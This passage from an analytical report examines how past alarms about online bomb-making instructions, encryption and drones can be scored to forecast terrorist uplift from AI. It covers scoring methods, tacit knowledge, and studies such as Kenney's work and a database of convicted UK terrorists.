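# What past alarms about drones, encryption and online instruction teach about forecasting terrorist use of AI

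## What terrorist uplift means and why past alarms are used to forecast it

Since the 1990s, officials, researchers and journalists have warned that weapon instructions on the internet, encrypted messages and civilian drones would make terrorists more dangerous. They now give much the same warning about artificial intelligence. Enough time has passed to see whether the earlier warnings came true, so they can serve as evidence in judging the new one.

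As of December 2026, terrorists are known to use chatbots. *“Tell me how to make a bomb”*, a study by Renard, Cook and Vlagyimirova (2026) for the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), counted at least eleven plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI, meaning software that produces text, images or code on request. Forecasters still don't know how much additional harm this use will cause, and they can't work that out from a count of plots.

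### Use and uplift

A dual-use technology is made for ordinary purposes but can also be used for violence. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* (Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, 2026) gives the example of the Memopark, a Swiss clockwork timer that reminded motorists when their parking was about to run out. In the 1970s the Provisional IRA, the largest republican armed group in the Northern Ireland conflict, found that it also made a cheap and reliable bomb timer. By this standard nearly everything is dual-use, including the telegraph and the steam-powered printing press, both of which helped nineteenth-century terrorists reach an audience. Knowing that a tool is dual-use is therefore little help in judging its danger, and a forecaster needs to know how much it adds to what terrorists can already do.

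Uplift is the extra chance or scale of success that a tool gives an attacker over the best alternative already available. As an invented example, suppose a plotter would succeed 10% of the time with a search engine, a library and some friends, and 12% of the time with a chatbot as well. The uplift is two percentage points, or a ratio of 1.2. If an attacker uses a chatbot only to look up a street map, a police report could accurately record that he used AI, but any free map website would have served him equally well, so his uplift is close to zero. The eleven plots that ICCT identified are cases of use, and it is much harder to establish how many of them are also cases of uplift.

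Organisations that rely on the word "uplift" mean different things by it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Gipiškis et al., 2026) compares several definitions. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, count any increase in human performance that comes from access to AI. The British government's AI safety institute means the ways bad actors might use AI for harmful tasks in the real world. The AI company Anthropic has a similar concern, centred on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but does not define how to measure it. OpenAI rarely uses the term, and has used it for the difference between one version of a model and the next. That last usage could badly mislead a forecaster, because a new model can far outscore an old one while its user still gains nothing over an ordinary web search.

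Estimating uplift requires a comparison group. Gipiškis and colleagues point out that AI may not be the cause when its users perform better, since people who adopt it may differ from those who don't. Likewise, a plotter who plans for months and asks a chatbot dozens of questions may simply be more determined than one who does neither. Researchers can randomly assign volunteers to work with or without AI, but they can't rerun a real plot without the chatbot, so judgments about real cases depend on reconstructing what the attacker could otherwise have found or done.

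The net effect can also be negative. Chatbots still invent facts, and Glazzard and colleagues note that a terrorist's use of one may give the authorities advance warning or evidence. They borrow the term "false affordance" for a tool that seems to offer its user something but doesn't.

Time saved is harder to classify as uplift. Glazzard and colleagues conclude that AI has so far made terrorist propaganda and research on targets more efficient without giving terrorists novel capabilities. Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, similarly expects AI to lower barriers to propaganda, recruitment and planning without transforming terrorism overnight. Saving an afternoon changes nothing for a lone attacker who would have gone ahead anyway, but it might allow a group that runs many plots to run more of them. Broekaert and Clarke (2026), in *The Pandemonium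 Narrative and Its Limits*, accept that AI makes the more likely scenarios only moderately more severe, but warn that small efficiencies can compound into large effects. None of these writers disputes that the gains per task are modest, but they differ over whether those gains add up, which a forecaster can eventually check.

### Why instructions may not produce a weapon

Most worries about AI and terrorism start from the fear that a chatbot will tell someone how to build a terrible weapon. Building one often also takes tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that comes from doing a task and is hard to pass on in writing. The usual example is riding a bicycle. An article in The Independent on nuclear weapons noted that nobody teaches a child to ride with a long list of instructions. Chatbots provide explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and then store, copy and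 send to a stranger. Physics Today's *Learning to Build the Bomb* quotes the sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie on this distinction between tacit and explicit knowledge.

The best-documented evidence comes from nuclear weapons. Dennis (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, describes the second US weapons laboratory, which opened at Livermore in 1952. Its designers were well trained and had access to all the written knowledge of Los Alamos, which had developed the first bombs, but their first two tests fizzled, and one failed to knock down the tower that held the device. They failed partly because they were trying novel designs, so the case is an imperfect test of what written knowledge can do. Pakistan is perhaps a better one. According to news reports, it received Chinese bomb blueprints in 1982, along with enough enriched uranium for two weapons.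 Dennis judges that this did little to speed up Pakistan's programme, because the Pakistanis still had to learn how to build the bomb.

According to Dennis, a weapons programme that lacks skill fails more often at the start, costs more and takes longer, but rarely stops. For a state with patience and money, that is a delay. A small cell in hiding has less of both, and secrecy makes its task harder. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, found that the same intangible obstacles that hampered large state programmes also constrained Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons, and that working in secret restricts how knowledge spreads within a programme.

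Terrorist groups can lose skills they have gained. The Islamic State built increasingly lethal vehicle bombs in Iraq and Syria through years of trial and error, but their quality fell towards the end of the battle of Mosul in 2017. Broekaert and Clarke attribute the decline mainly to the deaths of so many of the group's skilled engineers. Whatever the group had written down did not make up for their loss. Broekaert and Clarke draw on earlier researchers, including Michael Kenney, who rates practical experience well above abstract technical knowledge.

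Two trials from February 2026 suggest that AI can give novices knowledge of biology without making them measurably better at laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) found that 5.2% of novices with AI completed the core sequence of tasks in a physical laboratory, against 6.6% of those without it, a difference well within chance. The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, and the best models of late 2026 are far stronger.

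There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a protection. The first is that work that once required skill can stop requiring it. Dennis describes the early years of PCR, a method for copying DNA, when each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Manufacturers later standardised the method and built the skill into a machine that laboratories now buy. Whenever a consumer product takes over skilled work in this way, an attacker can do that work without years of practice.

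The second is that many attacks need hardly any skill. Glazzard and colleagues observe that while political leaders were warning about exotic weapons, terrorists were discovering how much they could do with knives and vehicles. A chatbot can add little to attacks that crude. If it also cannot easily supply the hands-on practice that the most complex weapons demand, it is most likely to help with attacks of intermediate difficulty, where a plotter could do the work and lacks only a fact or a correction.

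### What it means to call an alarm a panic

To call an alarm a panic is to claim that concern was out of proportion to the evidence. Threat inflation is a related charge, that someone presented a danger as larger than the evidence supports, whether or not the public became afraid. A critic who applies either label without checking what evidence existed at the time of the warning has assumed the answer. Knowing what happened next also helps, but it doesn't settle the matter alone. A forecaster who gives an event a 10% chance should expect it not to happen nine times in ten, so a reasonable warning may not come true, and a warning with no evidence behind it can come true by luck.

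Glazzard and colleagues argue that AI is the latest in a line of inflated threats. They rely on the concept of an availability cascade, which the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein described in 1998: people repeat a fear, the repetition makes it seem more plausible, and so more people repeat it. In 2003 Tony Blair, then Britain's prime minister, used the link between terrorism and weapons of mass destruction to help justify invading Iraq. In 2009 President Obama warned of terrorists causing mass disruption with a few keystrokes. By May 2026, Glazzard and colleagues write, nobody could confidently attribute a single destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. They add that money and attention devoted to imaginary plots are not available for real ones, or for hostile states and organised criminals, whose misuse of AI they consider potentially far more serious.

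These are good examples, but they suit the argument. The same article credits researchers who saw early that terrorists would livestream their attacks, so some predictions by analysts have been correct. Also, two failed predictions about other technologies don't show that a third is wrong.

Another criticism concerns how institutions come to expect a threat. *The inescapable future of AI-enabled security* (Martini, 2026) examines two reports on AI and terrorism that the UN's Counter-Terrorism Centre and its crime and justice research institute published jointly in 2021. The two bodies conceded that they had found no concrete evidence of terrorists intending to use AI, but called it prudent to assume that terrorists knew about it. They asked "whether – or perhaps better when" AI would become a terrorist tool. Of 27 experts, 44% thought malicious use by terrorists very likely and the other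 56% thought it somewhat likely. Experts also rated the likelihood of invented scenarios, from a drone swarm that kills an activist (2.8 out of 5) to a bombing that relies on fake passports (3.8). Martini argues that such figures make speculation look like measurement, and that the reports treat uncertainty itself as a reason to act.

This is a persuasive account of how an institution reasons, but it can't show that the institution was wrong. Terrorists did take up AI within about four years, so the 2021 expectation of *use* has come true, even though the evidence for it was thin. We don't yet know whether serious harm will follow. A score of 3.8 out of 5 doesn't correspond to any stated probability, so later events can hardly count for or against it.

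The opposite complaint is that analysts dismiss threats too soon. In October 2019 a gunman attacked a synagogue in Halle, Germany, with homemade weapons that reportedly included 3D-printed parts. The weapons jammed three times, which probably saved many lives. In *Terrorists and Technological Innovation*, Gartenstein-Ross, Clarke and Shear (2020) argue that it would be a mistake to dismiss the attack as a failure, because they see a bungled attack as an early point on a learning curve with four phases. First, a group tries a new technology and does badly. Then it improves, with setbacks, as commercial products improve. Next, it makes a breakthrough and its success rate climbs sharply. Finally, companies and governments develop countermeasures.

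The curve is weak because it came from cases of success. Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues illustrate it with social media and drones, which militants eventually mastered. A technology that militants tried, bungled and abandoned would never have suggested a curve. The curve also has no timescale. In the researchers' own account of drones, 22 years passed between Aum Shinrikyo's crashed remote-controlled helicopter in 1994 and the Islamic State's first known success with a weaponised drone in 2016. The curve gives a forecaster no way to tell whether a jammed gun or a useless chatbot answer is the first of four phases or a dead end.

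The dispute continues. Semafor's *Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones* (2026) invoked the "failure of imagination" that the official inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001 had criticized. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, writes that the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram already uses AI in combat and daily life. Glazzard and colleagues want researchers to restrain their imaginations and stick to the evidence. Each side can name past cases that support its view, and progress requires scoring those cases by a common rule.

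### Why these three technologies

Online instructions, encryption and drones each help an attacker in a different way. Instructions spread knowledge. Encryption hides communication by scrambling messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them. Drones give an attacker the physical ability to watch or strike from the air.

AI may do some of what online instruction, encryption and drones each do. A chatbot that answers technical questions resembles an interactive instruction manual. One that reassures an attacker and guides them through a plot would do some of the work that terrorist organisers have needed private messages to do. AI software that helps steer an aircraft adds to what the aircraft can do. The comparison with encryption is the weakest, because a chatbot mainly removes the need for one of the two people in a conversation rather than hiding what they say. Separating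 these uses at least lets a forecaster compare each one with past successes and disappointments.

Three cases would prove little even if all three warnings had come true. If such warnings came true only 37% of the time, three out of three would still come true about once in twenty tries. The cases also aren't fully independent. Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues use two examples, drones and the remote direction of attackers, and the Islamic State made the breakthrough in both. It had a bureaucracy and operations divisions that few terrorist groups can match.

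These cases also come to mind because they are famous, which makes them a biased sample. People remember technologies that militants used to dramatic effect and ones that governments and companies fought over for years. They forget warnings that came to nothing and useful tools that nobody warned about, such as the parking timer. The share of famous alarms that came true is therefore a poor estimate of the share of all alarms that do, and it isn't obvious whether it is too high or too low.

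## How to score an old warning against what happened

A fair scorer settles the scoring rule before looking at the results. The scorer records the exact claim, fixes the date by which it should have come true, finds out what did happen, grades that outcome at five levels, and lists the warning signs that people could already see at the time.

Terrorism analysts have seldom worked this way. Bakker (2012), in *Forecasting Terrorism*, reviewed more than sixty publications about the future of terrorism and found that their forecasts had a poor track record, used almost no method, and mostly described the present. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that most arguments about long-range forecasts of any kind rest on hand-picked anecdotes.

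### Recording the claim

A record should hold the warning's original wording, date, actor, place, deadline and any stated probability. The original wording matters because details change in retelling. In a 2004 book on nuclear terrorism, the Harvard scholar Graham Allison judged that a nuclear terrorist attack "on America" in the decade ahead was more likely than not, as quoted in *Terror predictions* (Mueller, 2012), a dated list of such statements. When Allison looked back on the forecast in *Nuclear Terrorism* (2018), he gave the place as "somewhere in the world". Both versions failed, but a terrorist nuclear bomb in Karachi would have made only the second one true.

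The warnings below, most of them from Mueller's list, show how much the details vary.

| Warning | Predicted event | Place | Deadline | Stated chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Negroponte, letter to the UN, April 2003 | Al-Qaeda attempts an attack with a nuclear or other weapon of mass destruction | None | April 2005 | "High probability" |
| Graham Allison, book, 2004 | Nuclear terrorist attack | America | 2014 | "More likely than not" |
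| James Loy, US homeland security official, February 2005 | "Any attack of any kind" | None | None | "Could" |
| Senator Richard Lugar's survey of experts, 2005 | Nuclear attack by terrorists or a state | None | 2015 | 29.2% on average |
| US commission on weapons of mass destruction, 2008 | Terrorists use such a weapon | Anywhere | End of 2013 | "More likely than not" |

Small differences in a warning's wording can change whether it is scored as right or wrong. Negroponte predicted only an attempt, so even a bungled plot would have proved him right. In *Statement of Senator Bob Graham*, the commission's chairman defined the weapons in its warning as nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological, so a crude chemical device would have counted as well as a nuclear bomb.

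It also matters whether a warning identifies the attacker. Mueller's list includes a claim President Clinton reportedly made in the 1990s, that there was a 100 percent chance of a chemical or biological attack in the United States within ten years. Letters containing anthrax killed five people there in 2001, so the claim came true. But the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at a US Army laboratory, so anyone who had taken the claim as a warning about foreign terrorists would have been wrong about the attacker.

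The stated chance is often the hardest part of a warning to pin down. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has spent decades scoring political forecasts, said in a class published by Edge (2015) that pundits describe vivid scenarios but leave out the conditions, the time frame and the likelihood, so nobody can check them. Even a phrase that seems to express a probability may not convey one. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* reports a poll in which people took "fair chance" to mean anything from 15% to 75%.

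Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012) found a way to score such language in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*. They extracted 237 predicted events from fourteen intelligence and commercial forecasts and asked several readers what probability the forecast implied for each event, regardless of the readers' own views. Other raters, who had not seen the forecasts, judged whether each event had happened. The implied probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 11 percentage points on average, which is similar to the error in studies where experts gave numerical probabilities.

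Hindsight may have biased the scores. The readers did most of their work years after the events, and they might have read more confidence into predictions they knew had come true. Forecasts they read before the events scored no worse, which is reassuring, but there were only three such documents. Muehlhauser wanted more validation before relying on the method. That caution seems right for a single warning, since a 70% inferred by readers is their interpretation, and the speaker may have meant something else.

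Statements that something "could" or "might" happen should be recorded but not scored. In the early 1980s the terrorism researcher Brian Michael Jenkins remarked that terrorists might fly hijacked airliners into large buildings. In RAND's *Can We Predict Where Terrorists Will Strike Next?* (2017), he declines credit for foresight because hijackers had threatened to crash a plane into a nuclear site in 1972 and he had raised the idea only as a possibility. A scorer who gives Jenkins no credit can't penalise other people when something they said could happen never does.

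In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) scored 81 forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020, and rewrote "it is possible" as a plain assertion. That may be tolerable when checking whether a technology arrived, but with terrorism it would count every possibility someone raised as a prediction.

### Warnings with no deadline

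Officials often say that an attack is "only a matter of time". An attack would confirm this warning, but no period without one can refute it, because the warning has no deadline.

The phrase "only a matter of time" can also describe very different risks, because any steady yearly chance builds towards certainty. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) gives the chance of at least one event in *T* years as 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*, where *f* is the chance in one year. A risk of 1% a year comes to 63.4% over a century, and Allison calculates that a risk of 10% a year comes to 99.5% over fifty years. Two officials with those yearly estimates could both honestly use the phrase. But the first would expect about a 5% chance of an event within five years and 10% within ten, while the second would expect 41% and 65%.

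Kott and Perconti dropped forecasts that had no clear time horizon. This makes scoring less ambiguous, but it would exclude some of the most influential warnings about terrorism and leave a sample of unusually careful speakers. Lehner and colleagues assigned a period where a document gave none, which seems fairer. A scorer can check every open-ended warning at five years and again at ten, report both results, and state that the speaker did not choose those dates. The cut-offs have to be the same for everybody. A warning from 2024 has reached neither date by December 2026, so it stays pending.

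When a speaker gives both a vague warning and a dated one, the scorer should use the dated one. For example, in a 2008 article from Harvard's Belfer Center, Allison called a terrorist nuclear attack on a great city "inevitable" on the current trajectory, and more likely than not by 2014.

Predicted events can also happen late. Kott and Perconti describe a study by Fye and colleagues that allowed a margin of 30% of the forecast's length, so a ten-year forecast counted as correct if the event came within three years of the predicted date. Even with that margin, only 38% of forecasts up to five years ahead succeeded, and 14% of those eleven or more years ahead. No reasonable margin would cover a wait like the 22 years for armed drones. A warning that early should be scored as a false alarm at ten years, with a note that the event came later.

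### Grading the outcome

A false alarm is a warning whose predicted event had not occurred by its deadline, or by the scorer's stated cut-off if it had none. That verdict alone is too coarse, because warnings predict different things. So the scorer grades each technology separately at five levels of outcome:

1. Interest: terrorists discuss the technology or try to get it.
2. Use: they employ it in a plot.
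3. A successful attack: they carry out an attack with its help.
4. A gain over the alternative: it gives them uplift.
5. A visible change in total harm: deaths, injuries or damage rise beyond what would otherwise have happened.

A case counts as a real gain if it reaches at least the fourth level. The Halle gunman, for example, used homemade weapons, but his guns kept jamming, so his case hardly counts as a gain.

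A miss is a real gain for terrorists that forecasters dismissed or did not foresee. The internet is a likely example. According to Jenkins, analysts overlooked it but worried for years about surface-to-air missiles, which terrorists have rarely used.

Two people should grade each case independently, preferably without knowing what the warning predicted. Even when both of Lehner and colleagues' raters gave a definite answer on whether an event had happened, they agreed only 79% of the time. A finding is weak if it depends on how one disputed case is graded. Tetlock and colleagues checked for this by rescoring everything with disputed outcomes reversed. For instance, experts still beat non-experts when Iran was treated as having acquired nuclear weapons.

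The scorer then notes which of seven candidate signals were visible when the speaker gave the warning:

- repeated buying through supply networks
- dedicated units with training and a safe place to practise
- consumer products that take over the skilled work
- successful use in combat
- propaganda and manuals
- demonstrations by officials or researchers
- statistics from an interested agency

Only evidence from before the warning counts. Hindsight makes this rule hard to follow, and using an AI model as the scorer doesn't solve the problem. *Hindcast* (2026) points out that a model asked about a past event may remember how it turned out. It therefore lets the model search only a frozen archive from before the forecast date, which limits what the model can look up but not what it learned in training. A human scorer can at least follow the same rule and consult only documents from before the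 warning.

### Scoring a forecast that gives a number

The Brier score measures how far a stated probability was from the outcome. It is (*f* − *x*)², where *f* is the forecast probability and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is a perfect score and 1 is the worst possible. Suppose one forecaster gives an attack an 80% chance, another gives it 10%, and the attack does not happen. The first scores 0.8² = 0.64 and the second scores 0.1² = 0.01. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

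Allison turned his "more likely than not" into a bet of $51 against $49 that an act of nuclear terrorism would occur by the end of 2014. He lost, and the 51% forecast his bet implied scores 0.26, compared with 0.09 for the average expert in Lugar's survey.

Allison compares his estimate to a slightly weighted coin and argues that a single toss can't refute it. He is right that one toss is weak evidence, but the evidence accumulates. In 2018 he again put the odds at 51% or higher, this time for an attack by the end of 2024, and that deadline also passed without one. If the chance was 51% each time, both periods would pass without an attack about 24% of the time. If it was 5%, they would do so about 90% of the time, which makes the actual outcome nearly four times as probable under the lower estimate.

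A forecaster can get a good Brier score on rare events without knowing anything about them, so a score is informative only when compared with what a simple rule would have scored. Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers. Over 25 years, the answer was yes to five of the 42 questions. A forecaster who always gave a probability of zero would have scored 0.12, where 0 is a perfect score.

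The Brier score also penalises forecasters only lightly for dismissing disasters. If a catastrophe happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance scores 0.98 and one who gave it 10% scores 0.81. Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score for such events, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, without the minus sign. The same two forecasters score 4.6 and 2.3, where lower is again better.

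Expertise helps in some subjects and not in others. When specialists in nuclear proliferation gave an event more than a 50% chance, they were wrong 23% of the time, against 45% for non-specialists. On secession and border changes, specialists were wrong 24% of the time and non-specialists 27%. A scorer therefore shouldn't assume that a warning deserves extra weight just because an expert gave it.

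### From a signal to a probability

A forecast about a new technology starts from a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in comparable past cases. Those cases form the reference class, and the choice of class can matter more than any later arithmetic. Tetlock and colleagues asked about 21 countries in each year, chosen because they had a weapons programme, had abandoned one or could plausibly start one. Five events among those candidates gave a base rate of 12% over 25 years. If each list had included every country in the world, about 200, the same five events would have given a base rate of about 1%.

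For terrorism, the reference class might be every civilian invention, only those that officials warned about, or only those that militants had already tried. There is no formula for choosing the right one, so the scorer should choose before counting and then show how the answer changes with a different choice.

A likelihood ratio measures how far a signal should move the starting estimate. It is how much more often the signal appears before real gains than before false alarms. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a signal appeared before three of four real gains and one of four false alarms. The ratio is 3/4 divided by 1/4, or 3. Bayes' rule then says:

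odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

An estimate of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying by 3 gives odds of 0.75, which is a probability of 0.75 / 1.75, or about 43%. If the signal is absent, the ratio is 1/4 divided by 3/4, or one third, which lowers the estimate from 20% to about 8%.

With so few cases, a single one can change the estimate substantially. If the signal had appeared before two of the four false alarms instead of one, the ratio would be 1.5 and the estimate would rise only to 27%. Signals can also overlap. Two independent signals, each with a ratio of 3, would raise an estimate of 20% to 69%. But a group that buys parts in bulk probably also has a unit that trains with them, so the second signal may add almost nothing to the first.

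### Errors that survive careful scoring

A sample of famous warnings gives a biased success rate, however carefully it is scored. Mueller's list is useful because it gives dates and sources, but he is a well-known sceptic about the terrorist threat, and someone more worried about it would have compiled a different list. If the success rate depends on who collected the cases, the sample has this bias. A better method is to choose a type of source first, such as every annual threat assessment from a given decade, and score every claim in it. The scorer must also start from gains terrorists actually made and look for earlier warnings of them, because a list of warnings leaves out the gains no one predicted. Even a complete set of published forecasts is lopsided, because writers mostly discuss what they think will happen. In Lehner and colleagues' documents, the events that did not occur still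 had an average implied probability of 52%.

Secret plots are missing from the data. Jenkins observes that if the 11 September hijackers had been arrested a week earlier, people might have dismissed their plan as far-fetched. Successful attacks are hard to hide, so the gap mainly affects the counts of interest and use. A sudden jump in known cases after a trial or the release of an archive is one sign of this gap. Until such evidence comes out, "none known" is a more accurate entry than "none".

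Some warnings may prevent the event they predict. President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Mueller treats this as typical alarmism, while Allison (2009) replies that the warning spurred the efforts that prevented that outcome. HSToday similarly defends the experts in Lugar's survey on the grounds that the US government took the danger seriously and acted.

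This defence is sometimes true, but anyone whose prediction fails can use it, so it needs evidence of its own. If a warning prevented what it predicted, a specific measure should have followed it, and there should be signs that the measure stopped someone, such as failed attempts or attacks in places without that protection. Allison lists real measures, including the removal of weapons-usable material from more than a dozen countries. They show that routes to a bomb were closed, but not that any group had got far along one. He also thought other dangers had grown, so by his own account these measures had not brought the risk for the following decade below even odds.

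The 2008 commission's forecast had a built-in defence, because it applied only if the world failed to act. *The Clock Is Ticking*, from the same Commission on the Prevention of Weapons of Mass Destruction Proliferation and Terrorism, repeats the forecast's opening condition: "Unless the world community acts decisively and with great urgency". Without a definition of "decisively", nobody can tell whether the world met that condition. The Cato Institute's *Predicting alarmism* complained that the commission never explained how it reached its estimate, so nobody can work out which measures should have lowered it either. A scorer should judge such a warning on whether the event happened, list the countermeasures beside the result, and never count a quiet period as a success for the forecaster.

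The opposite mistake is to blame a technology for harm that would have happened anyway. Wars drive the global totals for terrorism deaths. Jenkins notes that five countries, including Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan, accounted for 74% of those deaths in 2015. Any tool that spread during those wars will seem to have arrived along with a surge in killing. If groups without the tool became deadlier at the same rate, the tool probably wasn't the cause. The best check is to compare the same group's attacks with and without the tool, in the same place and period. If no such comparison exists, the scorer should leave the fourth level blank.

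## Weapon instructions on the internet

In May 1995, less than a month after a truck bomb destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City, a US Justice Department official described a news article to a Senate subcommittee. According to the article, someone had posted directions for the same type of bomb on the internet within hours of the attack, and another post explained how to improve the bomb. Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed making it a crime to spread such instructions while intending or knowing that someone would use them to commit a crime. The Senate approved her proposal unanimously, but House and Senate negotiators replaced it with an order for a study.

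### The 1997 warning

The Department of Justice's *Report on the Availability of Bombmaking Information* (1997) concluded that anyone who wanted such instructions could easily get them, on the internet or elsewhere. One member of the department's committee found more than 110 bomb-making texts on a single website. The Library of Congress also held at least 50 publications on the subject, and the FBI's explosives unit had collected 48 underground ones that anybody could buy. A bombing suspect in Topeka, Kansas, said he had worked from an article in Reader's Digest. People who couldn't download a manual in 1997 could therefore often get a very similar one by post.

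The forecast came from the FBI and the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF), which expected bomb-making instructions to "continue to play a significant role" in terrorism and violence. Their best figure was the ATF's count of at least 30 bombings and four attempted bombings between 1985 and June 1996 in which investigators recovered instructions that the suspects had obtained from the internet. That is fewer than three bombings a year, and there is no total to compare them with. Having instructions also doesn't prove that a bomber learned from them.

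The Department of Justice was fairly open about these gaps. It called possession of a manual circumstantial evidence. It also noted that bombing incidents in the United States had risen almost fourfold between 1984 and 1994, but said it had no data on how much of the rise, if any, came from easier access to instructions. Few people could use the web for most of that decade, so the internet can't explain much of the increase.

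Some of the department's own cases suggest that published instructions could be of little use to a reader. Since 1970 it had learned of about 117 threats to set off a nuclear device, roughly half of which included sketches or phrases from public sources, including thrillers. It knew of no working device built from published information. In August 1996 two children in Massachusetts, aged 11 and 14, burned themselves badly while following instructions from the internet. One member of an online discussion group complained that a recipe had nearly blown his arms off.

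The warning had no deadline, so its cut-offs are 2002 and 2007. One attack in the first five years fits the warning well. In April 1999 David Copeland, a neo-Nazi acting alone, killed three people in London with nail bombs that he had learned to make from manuals he downloaded at an internet café. Without the internet, he might have ordered similar manuals by post, so although he used online instructions in a successful attack, it is uncertain how much the internet helped him.

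Feinstein's proposal became law that same year. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online*, the department's report helped it through Congress. The law applies only to people who share instructions intending them to be used for a violent federal crime, or knowing that a recipient intends to use them for one, so most manuals stayed online. It is therefore hard to argue that the law prevented a wave of bombings.

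### An online training camp

After 2001 the worry shifted from manuals to online training. Al-Qaeda had lost its camps in Afghanistan, and some analysts thought the internet might replace them. In 2006 the communication scholar Gabriel Weimann called the internet an "online terrorism university" for self-taught terrorists. Stenersen (2008), in *The Internet*, reviewed the manuals, videos and discussion forums that al-Qaeda's supporters used to see whether anyone was organising them into training.

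Reading material was much easier to find than teaching. The largest Arabic collection she found held about 300 documents and 10,000 pages, and its home page counter had passed 390,000 visits by April 2007. On one large forum, al-Firdaws, about 750 of 19,000 discussions (3.9%) were in the section on equipment and preparation, while 24% were in the section for communiqués and reports. Most of the forum's "experts" seemed to have little or no practical experience. Militants and their supporters had made at least 27 instruction videos, but 19 came from Hizballah, a Lebanese Shia group outside al-Qaeda. One forum member complained that a Hizballah video was useless to anybody without advanced skills.

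Only al-Qaeda's Saudi branch had systematically tried to train followers online. It published 22 issues of a training magazine and invited readers to email the editors with questions. The jihadist strategist Abu Mus'ab al-Suri wanted to move training into every Muslim home, but he still advised readers to make live explosives only under an experienced chemist's supervision.

Stenersen concluded that the internet was a resource bank, and more a "pre-school of jihad" than a "university". The cell that bombed trains in Madrid in 2004 had downloaded an online preparation course, but she doubted that it had influenced the attack much. Her colleague Petter Nesser, who had studied jihadist cells in Europe since the late 1990s, found only one that might have developed its skills entirely online. Stenersen could see only public websites, and private chats may have offered better teaching. She also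 said that the internet's role could change if al-Qaeda made a more organised effort.

### Kenney's case against learning from a manual

In *Beyond the Internet*, the political scientist Michael Kenney (2010) offered an explanation for why so few people had learned to carry out attacks from online instruction. He distinguished *techne*, abstract technical knowledge that a writer can set out in small, explicit steps, from *mētis*, practical skill, much of it tacit. He argued that attackers need both, but that the internet spreads *techne* well and *mētis* badly.

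His fuller argument and most of the cases are in the National Institute of Justice's *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2010). It drew on five months of fieldwork in Britain and Spain, where he interviewed many militants and dozens of police and intelligence officials. A manual can give the same bomb-making instructions everywhere, but competence takes repeated practice, which is noisy and looks suspicious. A plotter who practises at home risks arrest, but skipping practice leads to mistakes that can also alert the police.

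A training camp solves only part of this problem. Camps often taught guerrilla warfare, which is of limited use to someone who must rent a flat and buy supplies in a Western city without attracting attention. Some trainers also feared discovery and let students fire weapons or set off bombs only on the last day.

Kenney's clearest comparison is between two British plots. In 2007 a group that included medical doctors tried to bomb London and Glasgow with cars. The London bombs failed, and the attack on Glasgow airport killed only one of the attackers. Two years earlier, four men whom Kenney calls petty criminals had bombed London's transport system, killing 56 people including themselves. Two of the four had trained in Pakistan, and all of them knew Britain well. The doctors' education had not made up for their lack of bomb-making skill.

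He used the Madrid bombing to show the value of criminal experience. Some of the plotters had trafficked drugs, and a former miner gave them access to explosives. His third main example was the attacks of 11 September 2001. Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar had trained in Afghanistan and fought in Bosnia, but they struggled with English, flight training and even renting an apartment in California. Al-Qaeda replaced them as pilots with men who had lived in Germany for years.

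Kenney's earlier study, *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy, Final Report* (2008), also found that terrorists in Britain and Spain learned mostly through hands-on training from other terrorists. The Council on Foreign Relations reported one expert's similar judgment that the gunmen who attacked Mumbai in 2008 could never have succeeded without training in a physical camp.

These cases are better evidence that attackers need experience than that nobody can learn bomb-making from a screen. The September 11 example is about living in America, and in Madrid, contacts supplied what the plotters needed. Only the 2007 car bombs are a direct test of online technical instruction, and one failure can't show how often such instruction fails. Training in person doesn't guarantee success either. Faisal Shahzad spent weeks with instructors in Pakistan before his car bomb failed in Times Square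 in 2010.

### What convicted terrorists did online

Gill, Corner and colleagues looked beyond famous plots in *Terrorist Use of the Internet by the Numbers* (2017). They built a database of 223 terrorists who had been convicted in British courts or had died carrying out attacks in Britain. It covered jihadists and the extreme right from 1990 to the end of 2014. They left out Irish republicans because press reports rarely mentioned their online activity. Two coders went through news reports, court documents and other public sources for each person.

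| Behaviour | Share of the 223 |
|---|---|
| Learned online about some aspect of the intended activity | 54% |
| Prepared for an attack with online resources | 32% |
| Attended a terrorist training site | 22% |
| Used online resources to overcome a hurdle in planning | 10% |
| Chose a target after online research | 9% |

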